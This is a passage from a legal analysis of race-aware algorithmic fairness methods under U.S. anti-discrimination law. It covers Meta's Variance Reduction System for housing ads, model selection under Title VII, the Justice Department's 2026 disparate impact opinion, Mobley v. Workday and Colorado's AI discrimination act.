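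Accuracy does not excuse a classification either. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) cite older cases about sex. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a higher drinking age for men, although the state showed that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. Two years later, the Court ruled that a pension plan could not charge women more, even though women live longer on average. The Court said that "even a true generalization about the class" did not justify treating an individual woman differently. The pension case arose under Title VII rather than the Constitution. The constitutional test is stricter for race than for sex, so a university would have a harder time defending a racial generalization.

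Deborah Hellman offers probably the best defense of the race-aware model in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman argues that the law does not forbid every use of race in an algorithm, and that using race to decide which other facts are informative differs from treating race as a reason in itself. That distinction fits the experiment well, because the race-aware model used race largely to interpret high school records. But an applicant's result would still depend on their race. After 2023, the argument is unlikely to save a university's model, though no court has considered it for a model of this kind.

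A university could get some of the benefit from facially neutral information. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two students who each score 1,100 on the SAT. One comes from New Trier, a Chicago suburb with a median family income of $145,000, and the other from Englewood, a Chicago neighborhood where the median is under $20,000. A model that includes neighborhood income and school quality could learn that the same score is more impressive from Englewood, whatever the student's race. Kleinberg and colleagues think race sometimes adds information beyond such facts. If they are right, a race-blind model could narrow the difference between 7% and 19% but might not eliminate it.

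### Meta's system for housing ads

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted a more complicated use of race under a settlement with the federal government. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its software relied partly on users' race and sex to decide who saw housing ads. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, the complaint described ads for homes in mostly Black zip codes going disproportionately to Black users, and ads for homes in mostly white zip codes to white users.

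A court approved the settlement six days after the suit began. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta also agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

The system compares two audiences for each housing ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who see the ad. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates the racial makeup of both audiences from surnames and zip codes, using the same method as Upstart's monitor. It sorts people into four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. To protect privacy, it processes users in batches and adds random noise to the counts.

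Meta then calculates the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over the four groups, of |eligible share − actual share|.

Suppose the eligible audience for an apartment ad is 60% white, 20% Black, 15% Hispanic and 5% other, while the actual audience is 50%, 32%, 13% and 5%. The differences are 10, 12, 2 and 0 points, and the variance is half their total, or 12%. Meta would have to shift 12% of the ad's views between groups to match the eligible audience. Meta measures both audiences in views rather than people, so a group that spends more time on Facebook counts for more.

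To shift those views, Meta changes the ad's chances in an auction. Whenever there is space for an ad on someone's screen, advertisers' ads compete for it, and Meta's software normally sets the bids. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the company's engineers added a multiplier:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score.

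A program called a controller decides whether to raise the bid for a particular user. It receives a numerical summary of that user's activity, which leaves out race and sex, and a record of which groups have so far seen the ad too rarely or too often. In one version, the controller can also lower the bid. Meta trained a separate controller for sex, and the system changes the bid only if both controllers agree.

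In a two-week trial of the version that could move bids both ways, the share of housing ads with a racial variance above 10% fell by about 54%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023) sets out the targets that Meta and the government then agreed on. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81.0%. These targets applied to ads with at least 1,000 views, and the targets for ads with fewer views were slightly lower. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer that Meta paid and the government accepted, verified that Meta met its targets for the last four months of 2023. It reached the same conclusion for January to August 2024 in its fourth and fifth reports.

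Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, a hair product and college courses, and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

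Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible audiences, so Imana and colleagues estimated the target from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. Their test shows that the system moves the audiences of very different ads toward the same racial mix, but it does not show that this mix matches the eligible audience's.

On average, ads reached 9.8% fewer people when Meta's system was on and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups (Black and white users, or men and women) saw the ad less. The gap narrowed partly because the group that had seen more of the ad lost views that the other group did not gain. Model B, by contrast, increases the total number of loans. Imana and colleagues also tested a different method, which split an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers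 less. So the lower reach and higher cost came from Meta's design and were not necessary to reduce the gap.

Meta's targets count ads, regardless of how many people see them. Using public data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt the most-viewed 19% of ads, which account for 79% of all views, and still meet its 81% target for race. They did not show that Meta had done this. Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seemed to have much less effect than on housing ads. The hair product's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 55% to 60% when the researchers labeled it a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% when they labeled it a housing ad.

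Court oversight was due to last through June 27, 2026. No one appears to have publicly announced whether it ended on schedule or whether Meta still uses the system for housing ads.

### Does Meta classify individuals or correct totals?

Meta could argue that it corrects only totals. The system measures an ad's audience as a whole, and the controller never receives a user's race. Two users with the same activity summary get the same treatment even if one is Black and the other white.

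The way Meta trained the controller weakens this argument. During training, the controller earned a point for each view by someone in a group that had seen the ad too rarely and lost a point for each view by someone in a group that had seen it too often. It received only the combined score for a batch of users, but it learned to estimate each user's contribution. In effect, it learned to predict from people's activity whether they belonged to a group that had seen the ad too rarely. When a user opens Facebook, the system makes that prediction and changes the bid accordingly.

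Meta's system is better described as correcting totals by classifying individuals, roughly and without recording the result. A loan model uses income because it helps predict repayment, even if income is also related to race, whereas Meta's controller uses a person's activity because it helps predict their race or sex. Using activity this way comes close to what SFFA's lawyer called "a pure proxy for race". The system also steers each ad toward a racial target while the ad runs, which resembles the racial balancing Roberts condemned.

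*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* treats the settlement as a model for correcting biased outputs without violating the Harvard ruling. The chapter surveyed 75 state and federal bills on AI from 2022 to 2024. More than 80% of those aimed at discrimination called for testing or correcting a system's results, while only two of the 75 restricted a system's inputs. The chapter proposes reading the ruling narrowly, as a ban on adjusting for race "in real time" by admitting or rejecting particular candidates. Under that reading, institutions could still change their systems for the future if they did not upset anyone's settled expectations.

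This reading would protect Meta if it replaced a biased ad algorithm with a better one. The reading fits the Variance Reduction System less well, because the system adjusts bids in real time for individual users. Meta's strongest point under the chapter's test is that nobody has a settled expectation of seeing a particular ad. A user who misses one can still look for an apartment, whereas a rejected applicant cannot attend Harvard.

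The Equal Protection Clause binds the government that negotiated the racial targets, though not Meta. The two sides settled a year before the Harvard ruling, so no court had to decide whether those targets were constitutional. An agency that asked for the same remedy today would face a much more serious challenge.

### Group cutoffs and race-aware training

Developers can also use race in ways that Meta and Kleinberg and colleagues did not try, such as giving groups different cutoffs. A lender using Model A could lower the cutoff for Black applicants until it approved the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, a method computer scientists call equal opportunity. Model B narrows the gap between those shares from 51 percentage points to 23 while using a single standard for everyone.

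Separate cutoffs are almost certainly unlawful. Lowering the cutoff for Black applicants by 20 points has the same effect as adding 20 points to each of their scores. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan undergraduate admissions system that added 20 points to their scores on a 150-point scale. Ho and Xiang conclude that such cutoffs would also violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which matters more to private lenders.

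Race-aware training is harder to classify because the finished model applies one rule to everyone. Suppose a training program uses the formula given earlier, error rate + λ × gap, to choose among Model A, Model B and a Model C with a 22% error rate and a 5-point gap.

| Model | Error rate | Gap | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45 points | 24.5 | 29 |
| B | 20% | 22.5 points | 22.25 | 24.5 |
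| C | 22% | 5 points | 22.5 | 23 |

The program picks the model with the lowest score. With λ at 0.1, that is Model B, which is as accurate as Model A. With λ at 0.2, it is Model C, which is two points less accurate but has a smaller racial gap. A lender could defend Model B as it would any ordinary model choice. If it used Model C, it would have to explain that it accepted more errors to reduce the racial gap, and that explanation would help a challenger.

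The inputs a model relies on matter too. A penalty on the gap can lead training to give weight to a zip code that doesn't help predict repayment but raises approvals in Black neighborhoods. Such a model resembles Meta's controller, because it uses the zip code as a stand-in for race. A lender can check for this by retraining the model without the penalty and comparing the two versions. The lender has a good explanation for the result if the penalty mainly reduced the weight of inputs that made predictions less accurate for Black applicants, but probably not if it added inputs that don't improve predictions for anyone.

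Ho and Xiang are skeptical of methods that use race in training and leave it out of the finished model. They cite research showing that these methods can amount to treating groups differently in practice and can lose more accuracy than using race openly. The admissions experiment supports their point about accuracy. If a court ever allowed the use of race, a race-aware model might be the more narrowly tailored choice, because it would lose less accuracy for the same change in outcomes. But courts consider tailoring only after the government has shown a compelling interest, which is now much harder to do.

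### Affirmative action as a justification

Ho and Xiang argued that the law on affirmative action in universities was "fundamentally incompatible with fairness in machine learning". *Grutter* allowed universities to weigh race only as part of a general impression of an applicant, and an algorithm cannot form that impression without numbers. Ho and Xiang also doubted that a developer could call race just one factor among many, since Michigan's point system had counted many factors too.

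In *Harvard*, the Supreme Court has since rejected even the looser use of race allowed in *Grutter*. Their conclusion still holds for using race as an input, setting separate cutoffs by race and adjusting data by race. But it is too broad if it includes every fairness method, because a developer who compares finished race-blind models gives no applicant points for race.

As an alternative, Ho and Xiang turned to cases on government contracting. In *Richmond v. Croson*, the Supreme Court struck down a city's 30% quota for minority-owned subcontractors but left room for a city to remedy discrimination it had taken part in. Unlike the university cases, the contracting cases allow explicit numbers, but a government has to show how much of a disparity it caused and have a "strong basis in evidence" for the size of its remedy.

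Suppose a city scores companies bidding for contracts. Minority-owned companies score 10 points lower on average, and researchers carefully study the gap and attribute 4 of those points to biased ratings by city inspectors. Under Ho and Xiang's theory, the city could add up to 4 points to those companies' scores, but not 10. Such a study is difficult because a gap in scores does not show what caused it. Ho and Xiang therefore call for more research on causes and acknowledge that the approach has significant limits.

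The Harvard ruling left this route open in principle, because it still allows remedies for specific, identified discrimination. But lower courts have since required close proof of such discrimination. In *Ultima v. Department of Agriculture*, decided three weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Tennessee barred the government from presuming, when it admitted companies to a contracting program, that members of certain minority groups were disadvantaged. The government had not tied that presumption to specific discrimination in the industries concerned. *Rothe* had involved the same program, but the appeals court upheld the statute without ruling on the presumption, which was in the regulations.

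Jason Bent was more optimistic in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), concluding that both Title VII and the Constitution left room to justify race-aware fairness constraints. For a private employer, the most plausible basis is a voluntary affirmative action plan like the one in *Weber*, which does not require the employer to prove that it had discriminated. The employer might penalize the racial gap when training a hiring model, then remove the penalty after correcting a racial imbalance in the job.

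The Supreme Court has not overruled *Weber*, so this defense remains available under Title VII. It is less secure than when Bent wrote, because Gorsuch compared Title VII with Title VI. It does not cover lenders or landlords, and it cannot override the 1991 ban on separate cutoffs for employment tests.

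## The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact

Disparate impact has its firmest legal basis in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether those provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that they are not. The office would keep the provisions but read them so narrowly that few claimants could win. It also concluded that a neutral change made to alter racial results is intentional discrimination, which would cover many cases of model choice.

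### From legal pressure to a new reading of Title VII

The Office first argues that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so nearly every employer faces possible liability and will be tempted to make decisions by race to avoid disparities that could lead to a lawsuit. The Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race, and the Office reasons that the government may not push private employers into doing so either. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded the results of its firefighters' exam. The example shows that an employer can react this way, but the Office gives no data on how many do. New Haven also lost the case, which shows that Title VII already penalizes an employer that overreacts.

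The Office next argues that a race-neutral act meant to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against "the members of the racial group who are balanced down". It cites a sentence in *Callais* about race having "played a role" in a government's decision, though that sentence described earlier cases outside redistricting. It also cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the Fairfax school case, which is a dissent with no legal force. The Office itself extends the *Callais* sentence to decisions made at a government's behest. Without that extension, the sentence would not apply to private employers.

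This is the weakest step in the argument. No Supreme Court majority has adopted such a rule for neutral criteria that apply only to future applicants, and the appeals courts upheld the neutral plans in Fairfax and Boston.

If both steps are right, ordinary disparate impact liability pushes employers to discriminate and is unconstitutional. To avoid that conclusion, the Office reads Title VII as reaching only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". A gap in selection rates would then be possible evidence of an employer's motives, but would not be unlawful in itself.

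*Griggs* is an obstacle to this reading, because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power while accepting that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk that the company did mean to. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. That history makes a racial motive likely, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

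The Supreme Court had "updated" the test for Voting Rights Act claims in *Callais*, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the Justice Department's opinion as a call for the Court to update *Griggs* in the same way. That description is fair, since executive branch lawyers cannot revise a Supreme Court precedent themselves.

### Inclusive Communities and Ames

The Office relies heavily on *Inclusive Communities* (2015). In that case, a Dallas group that helps low-income families find homes alleged that Texas gave developers too many federal tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few for such housing in mostly white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, because the Act's text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives.

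Justice Kennedy's majority opinion also limited disparate-impact claims. A claimant cannot win with statistics alone and must identify a policy that caused the disparity. Defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interests behind their policies. Kennedy warned that without such safeguards defendants might adopt racial quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

The Office treats these safeguards as constitutional minimums that also apply to Title VII. It may rely on Kennedy's warnings, but he gave them while upholding liability without intent. The Office also cites his remark that court orders imposing racial targets might raise difficult constitutional questions. Just before that remark, Kennedy wrote that courts should try to eliminate racial disparities through race-neutral means, and shortly after it he approved of housing authorities using race-neutral tools to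 promote diversity. The Office mentions neither passage, and both are hard to reconcile with its view that a neutral act meant to change racial results is discrimination.

The Office also relies, to a lesser extent, on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that a state agency had denied her a promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower courts required additional evidence from plaintiffs who belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, holding that Title VII protects every individual on the same terms. The Office concludes that white workers can also bring disparate impact claims, though it concedes that *Ames* concerned only disparate treatment. It adds that an employer cannot defend against such a claim by pointing to the diversity that the challenged practice produces.

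An employer whose model selected white applicants at a lower rate than Black applicants would therefore have to defend the model as job-related. Model B would not create that problem, because it still selects white applicants at a higher rate. A white applicant could still sue for disparate treatment over the decision to adopt Model B, and under *Ames* he would not have to meet a higher standard than a Black plaintiff.

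### Three limits on liability

The Office would limit disparate impact claims in three ways, which it considers constitutionally necessary. It would make business necessity easier to prove by requiring an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. It would presume that common selection methods, including aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements, are job-related.

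That list is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which rejected a diploma requirement. In 1991, Congress said it was codifying business necessity as the Supreme Court had understood it before *Wards Cove*. Even *Wards Cove* required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way", which is more than the Office would require.

Under the Office's standard, almost any hiring model with a plausible connection to the job would pass. The 1978 federal guidelines require much more when a selection method has a disparate impact. The Office counts 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study and concludes that the requirement is unlawful. It also objects that the government pressures employers to measure racial effects, because an employer often has to measure them to find out whether it needs a study. It does not claim that an employer breaks the law by measuring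 them voluntarily.

The second limit is strict causation. A claimant would have to identify a specific practice and, when filing the suit, allege facts that plausibly show it caused the disparity. Applicants can easily identify a model as the practice if they know it screened them, but they often do not know, and they rarely have its selection rates before the court orders the employer to hand over records.

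Finally, the claimant would have to prove that an alternative with less impact serves the employer's goals "just as well", taking into account its cost and other burdens. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. The Office takes part of this rule from *Wards Cove*, although Title VII adopts the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. Earlier, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988) also treated cost as relevant, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion. Under this standard, Upstart's monitor could not have insisted on its preferred alternative, because that model's measured error was slightly worse than the baseline's.

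### An employer with Models A and B

Suppose an employer has two models with the same figures as the lender's Models A and B, and uses one to decide which of 1,000 applicants to interview. Applicants who would do the job well take the place of those who would have repaid a loan. The models are equally accurate, but Model B has the smaller racial gap.

If the employer keeps Model A after learning about Model B, a rejected Black applicant can use the refusal as evidence that the employer chose Model A partly because of its racial effect. The Office accepts that refusing an alternative with no downside makes such a motive more likely. The employer would answer that Model B selects ten more people who would do the job badly. That probably makes Model B's effectiveness debatable, so the applicant would lose. The refusal would support an inference of motive only if Model B were at least as good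 on every measure that mattered to the employer.

Suppose Model B is that good, and the employer adopts it because of its smaller gap. The employer has made a neutral change to alter racial results, and Model B selects 20 fewer white applicants. On the Office's account of neutral acts, this is intentional discrimination against white applicants. The employer therefore risks liability to white applicants if it adopts Model B and to Black applicants if it doesn't.

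The Office does not address this conflict. An employer can sometimes avoid it by giving another reason for the choice, such as the ten additional good workers that Model B finds. But the employer has no such reason when two models differ only in their racial effects.

Treating a refusal purely as evidence of why the employer used Model A could reconcile the two positions, but it would leave almost no effect to the words in Title VII that make an employer liable when it "refuses to adopt" a suitable alternative. No employer would have a duty to adopt Model B, and any employer could rebut the inference from its refusal by explaining that it did not want to choose a model by its racial results. A refusal would therefore never count against anyone.

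A better solution is to distinguish removing a needless barrier from pursuing racial balance. The Office accepts that Title VII still prohibits arbitrary and unnecessary barriers. If Model A rejects capable Black applicants whom an equally good model would select, replacing it removes such a barrier. An employer's refusal to adopt an alternative can hardly be evidence of discrimination if adopting it would have been illegal. The opinion is therefore coherent only if an employer may sometimes adopt an alternative because it has less disparate impact. But the Office never says so, and it states its rule on neutral acts without exceptions.

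The employer might instead invoke the strong-basis-in-evidence defense from *Ricci*. The Office points out that *Ricci* left open whether such a basis satisfies the Constitution. It also argues that Congress could not pressure employers to use racial preferences even when they have a strong basis in evidence. That argument applies to choosing Model B only if the choice is a racial preference. The EEOC's affirmative action guidelines allowed employers to adopt racial goals and timetables, and practices that would eliminate an adverse impact. The Office condemned the guidelines without considering whether neutral practices should be treated differently from racial goals.

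An employer that follows the opinion has good reason not to look for Model B, since it cannot refuse an alternative it has not found. Black and colleagues proposed a duty to search in order to remove this incentive.

### Objections to the opinion

Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on July 1, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The officials argue that Title VII was never limited to bad motives, because since 1964 it has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the Justice Department relied on Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignored how the majority reconciled disparate treatment with disparate impact. They also consider *Callais* a poor guide to employment law, because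 it concerned districts that a state had deliberately drawn by race.

The argument from the text is strong, and the Justice Department strengthened it three days after its June 9 opinion. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the Department advised the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that Act against some lenders, that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. It contrasted the Act with Title VII, which it listed among the statutes that expressly provide for disparate impact liability, and acknowledged that disparate impact discrimination can occur without intent. In the June 9 opinion, however, it had described Title VII's text as concerned with motives.

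A court can read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem only if the text allows that reading. If Title VII plainly covers unintended effects, a court has to decide whether Congress may impose liability for them.

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that Congress had the power to enact disparate impact law under both the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment. In the abstract of their essay, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they accuse the Justice Department of manufacturing a conflict between that law and the Equal Protection Clause. They deny that Title VII requires racial proportionality, and they find no evidence in the opinion that disparate impact law forces employers to discriminate.

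They are right about proportionality. An employer with a large racial gap is not liable if its test is job-related and no suitable alternative exists. Title VII also states that it does not require preferences to correct a racial imbalance, a provision the Office of Legal Counsel itself quotes. The lack of evidence is also a serious problem, because the opinion depends on a claim about how employers behave.

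But evidence about employers would not settle the whole dispute. Even when nobody uses quotas, disparate impact law requires an employer that knows of an equally good alternative to adopt it because of its effect on a group. Someone who believes that acting on a racial effect is always discrimination will see a conflict in that requirement, but someone who accepts Kim's earlier distinction between removing bias and giving a preference will not.

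According to Husch Blackwell, the former officials also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decision systems for unjustified barriers. They fear that employers will use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. Their worry is reasonable, because under the Justice Department's low bar for business necessity, an employer could defend a purchased model without any validation study. The National Women's Law Center (2026) also warns that the proposed changes would make it easier to exclude capable workers.

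### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump set the policy behind the opinion on April 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14281. The order calls for eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give enforcement of that liability low priority, according to the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a final rule that effectively ended disparate impact liability under Title VI, CBS News reported.

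According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate impact claims when it adopted a plan on June 4, 2026, that prioritizes intentional discrimination. On June 30 it rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans and the related section of its compliance manual. Husch Blackwell notes that this does not overturn *Weber* or *Johnson*, the Supreme Court decisions that allow some of those plans. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices.

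The FTC has dropped disparate impact claims in every context. It also criticizes Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Upstart's monitor and Meta used to estimate race, citing complaints of high error rates for racial minorities.

| Statute | Position of federal agencies | Private disparate impact suits |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI (federally funded programs) | The Justice Department has removed disparate impact from its rules, and HUD has proposed to do the same | Not allowed since *Sandoval* (2001) |
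| Title VII (employment) | The EEOC has stopped enforcing it | Allowed by the text |
| Fair Housing Act | HUD has proposed to withdraw its regulation | Allowed under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB, the FTC and the Justice Department hold that the Act does not allow it | Unsettled, because the Supreme Court has never ruled |

In 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel informally advised the CFPB that it could reasonably read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to include disparate impact. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and the Office now believes that the best reading of the Act excludes disparate impact.

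Both sides of a dispute over Model B could cite the Office's credit opinion. The Office reasons that a decision made without regard to a protected trait would be the same if the trait were different, so the trait did not cause it. A lender could point out that Model B gives a white applicant the same answer it would give an otherwise identical Black applicant. But the Office also holds that a lender discriminates if it bases decisions on a neutral characteristic it chose because it believed the characteristic would correlate with race. An opponent would argue that a lender also discriminates if it chooses a model for its racial effects.

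### Whom the opinion binds

When the Justice Department released the Title VII opinion, it announced that businesses could use hiring methods generally related to performance "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because results differ between groups. The department cannot guarantee this, because the opinion guides federal agencies but does not amend the statute or bind judges. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*, a law firm's advice to employers, describes the opinion's benefits as largely limited to dealings with federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that the opinion cannot protect employers from private suits or state enforcement.

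The EEOC could give employers more protection by issuing a new interpretation of its own. Title VII gives employers a defense if they rely in good faith on a written EEOC interpretation, even if a court later rejects it. The Justice Department's opinion does not qualify, because the EEOC did not issue it.

No court appears to have followed or rejected the opinion as of early December 2026.

### Mobley v. Workday

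Private disparate-impact litigation can continue without the federal agencies, as a lawsuit in California shows. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that after two rounds of motions to dismiss, Mobley's claims all rested on disparate impact. Three other plaintiffs have since joined him.

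The age claim has advanced furthest. On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed it to proceed as a collective action, which similarly situated people can choose to join. She reasoned that common evidence could show whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday later argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, a position that HR Dive notes two federal appeals courts had accepted. Lin rejected that argument, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

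The Justice Department's opinion does not threaten the age claim. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly set aside the age discrimination statute because courts do not apply strict scrutiny to age classifications. The race claim under Title VII is much more vulnerable. If Lin accepted the Office's reading, Workday could rely on a presumption that its tools are job-related, and the plaintiffs would need to identify an equally effective alternative.

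On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features that match résumés to job postings, measure how well applications fit an opening, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says each employer decides whether to turn them on and whom to reject.

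Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of those who joined the collective. It says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If Lin accepts these points, the case could fail as a collective action on questions of proof, whatever she thinks of the Justice Department's opinion. She has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

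The plaintiffs also have claims under California's employment discrimination law. On June 22, 2026, Lin let those claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues explain that such claims can cover a company's conduct in California even when the applicants live elsewhere. A Supreme Court decision that only narrowed Title VII would leave the state claims intact. But if the Court held that disparate impact liability unconstitutionally pressures employers to discriminate, the same reasoning would threaten state laws, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states too.

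## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

The Equal Protection Clause binds a state that orders a private lender to pick Model B, though not a private lender that picks it voluntarily. Colorado raised this problem in May 2024, when it gave private companies a broad duty to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The state has never enforced the law. Within two years, an AI company and the federal government had sued to block it, and the legislature had voted to replace it.

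### The duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about Colorado residents, including those on jobs, loans, housing and school places. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination".

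Most deployers had to run a risk management program and assess each system at least once a year. The assessment had to describe any risk of discrimination and what the deployer had done to reduce it. If a deployer discovered that its system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the state attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. A deployer that met all the requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

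The act set no limit on the gap in selection rates and did not mention less discriminatory algorithms. But a lender that measured Model A's gap, knew about Model B and did nothing might have struggled to show it had used reasonable care.

The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of race or another protected trait. The word "impact" brought in disparate impact, but "unlawful" limited the definition to what some other law already forbids, so a racial gap alone did not violate the act.

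The definition also protected people of every race, including white applicants whom Model B rejected. If the Justice Department's 2026 opinion is right that neutral changes made to alter racial results are intentional discrimination, Colorado's act would have prohibited the switch to Model B instead of encouraging it.

The act made two exceptions that matter for model choice. The first let a company use a system solely for self-testing to find, reduce or prevent discrimination. This covered running Models A and B on past applications to compare their racial effects, but not using Model B to decide real applications, because testing would then no longer be the sole purpose.

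The other exception covered using a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Under it, an employer could use software to find promising candidates at historically Black colleges and invite them to apply. The exception did not clearly allow an employer to favor anyone when choosing from the pool.

### xAI and the Justice Department sue

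Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged lawmakers to improve it significantly before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but changed nothing else.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argues that the act covers Grok because customers can use it to screen résumés or process mortgage documents. Its main claim is that the act would violate its right to free speech by forcing it to make Grok promote the state's views on racial justice. It also alleges that the act is too vague, regulates business outside Colorado, and violates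 the Equal Protection Clause by allowing discrimination that the state favors.

The federal government joined the case on April 24 with a broader equal protection claim. Like xAI, the Justice Department (2026) objects to the diversity exception, but it also objects to any requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department predicts that companies facing liability will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

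Weiser did not oppose the government's entry into the case, and he agreed to a pause. On April 27 a magistrate judge ordered him not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed that session, against violations that occur before the court rules on a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. As of mid-November 2026, the docket lists no answer from Weiser and no ruling on any of the constitutional claims, so Colorado has yet to defend the law in court.

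Lawmakers introduced a replacement bill on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Work on a replacement had begun before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have added urgency. An earlier draft, the AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), dates from March.

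### Weighing the equal protection claims

Both complaints make the diversity exception sound wider than it was. xAI describes it as covering discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which leaves out the words about expanding a pool. The exception only kept certain conduct outside Colorado's new definition of algorithmic discrimination, and the act left every other legal claim intact. An employer that preferred Black candidates when hiring could still have faced suits under Title VII and section 1981.

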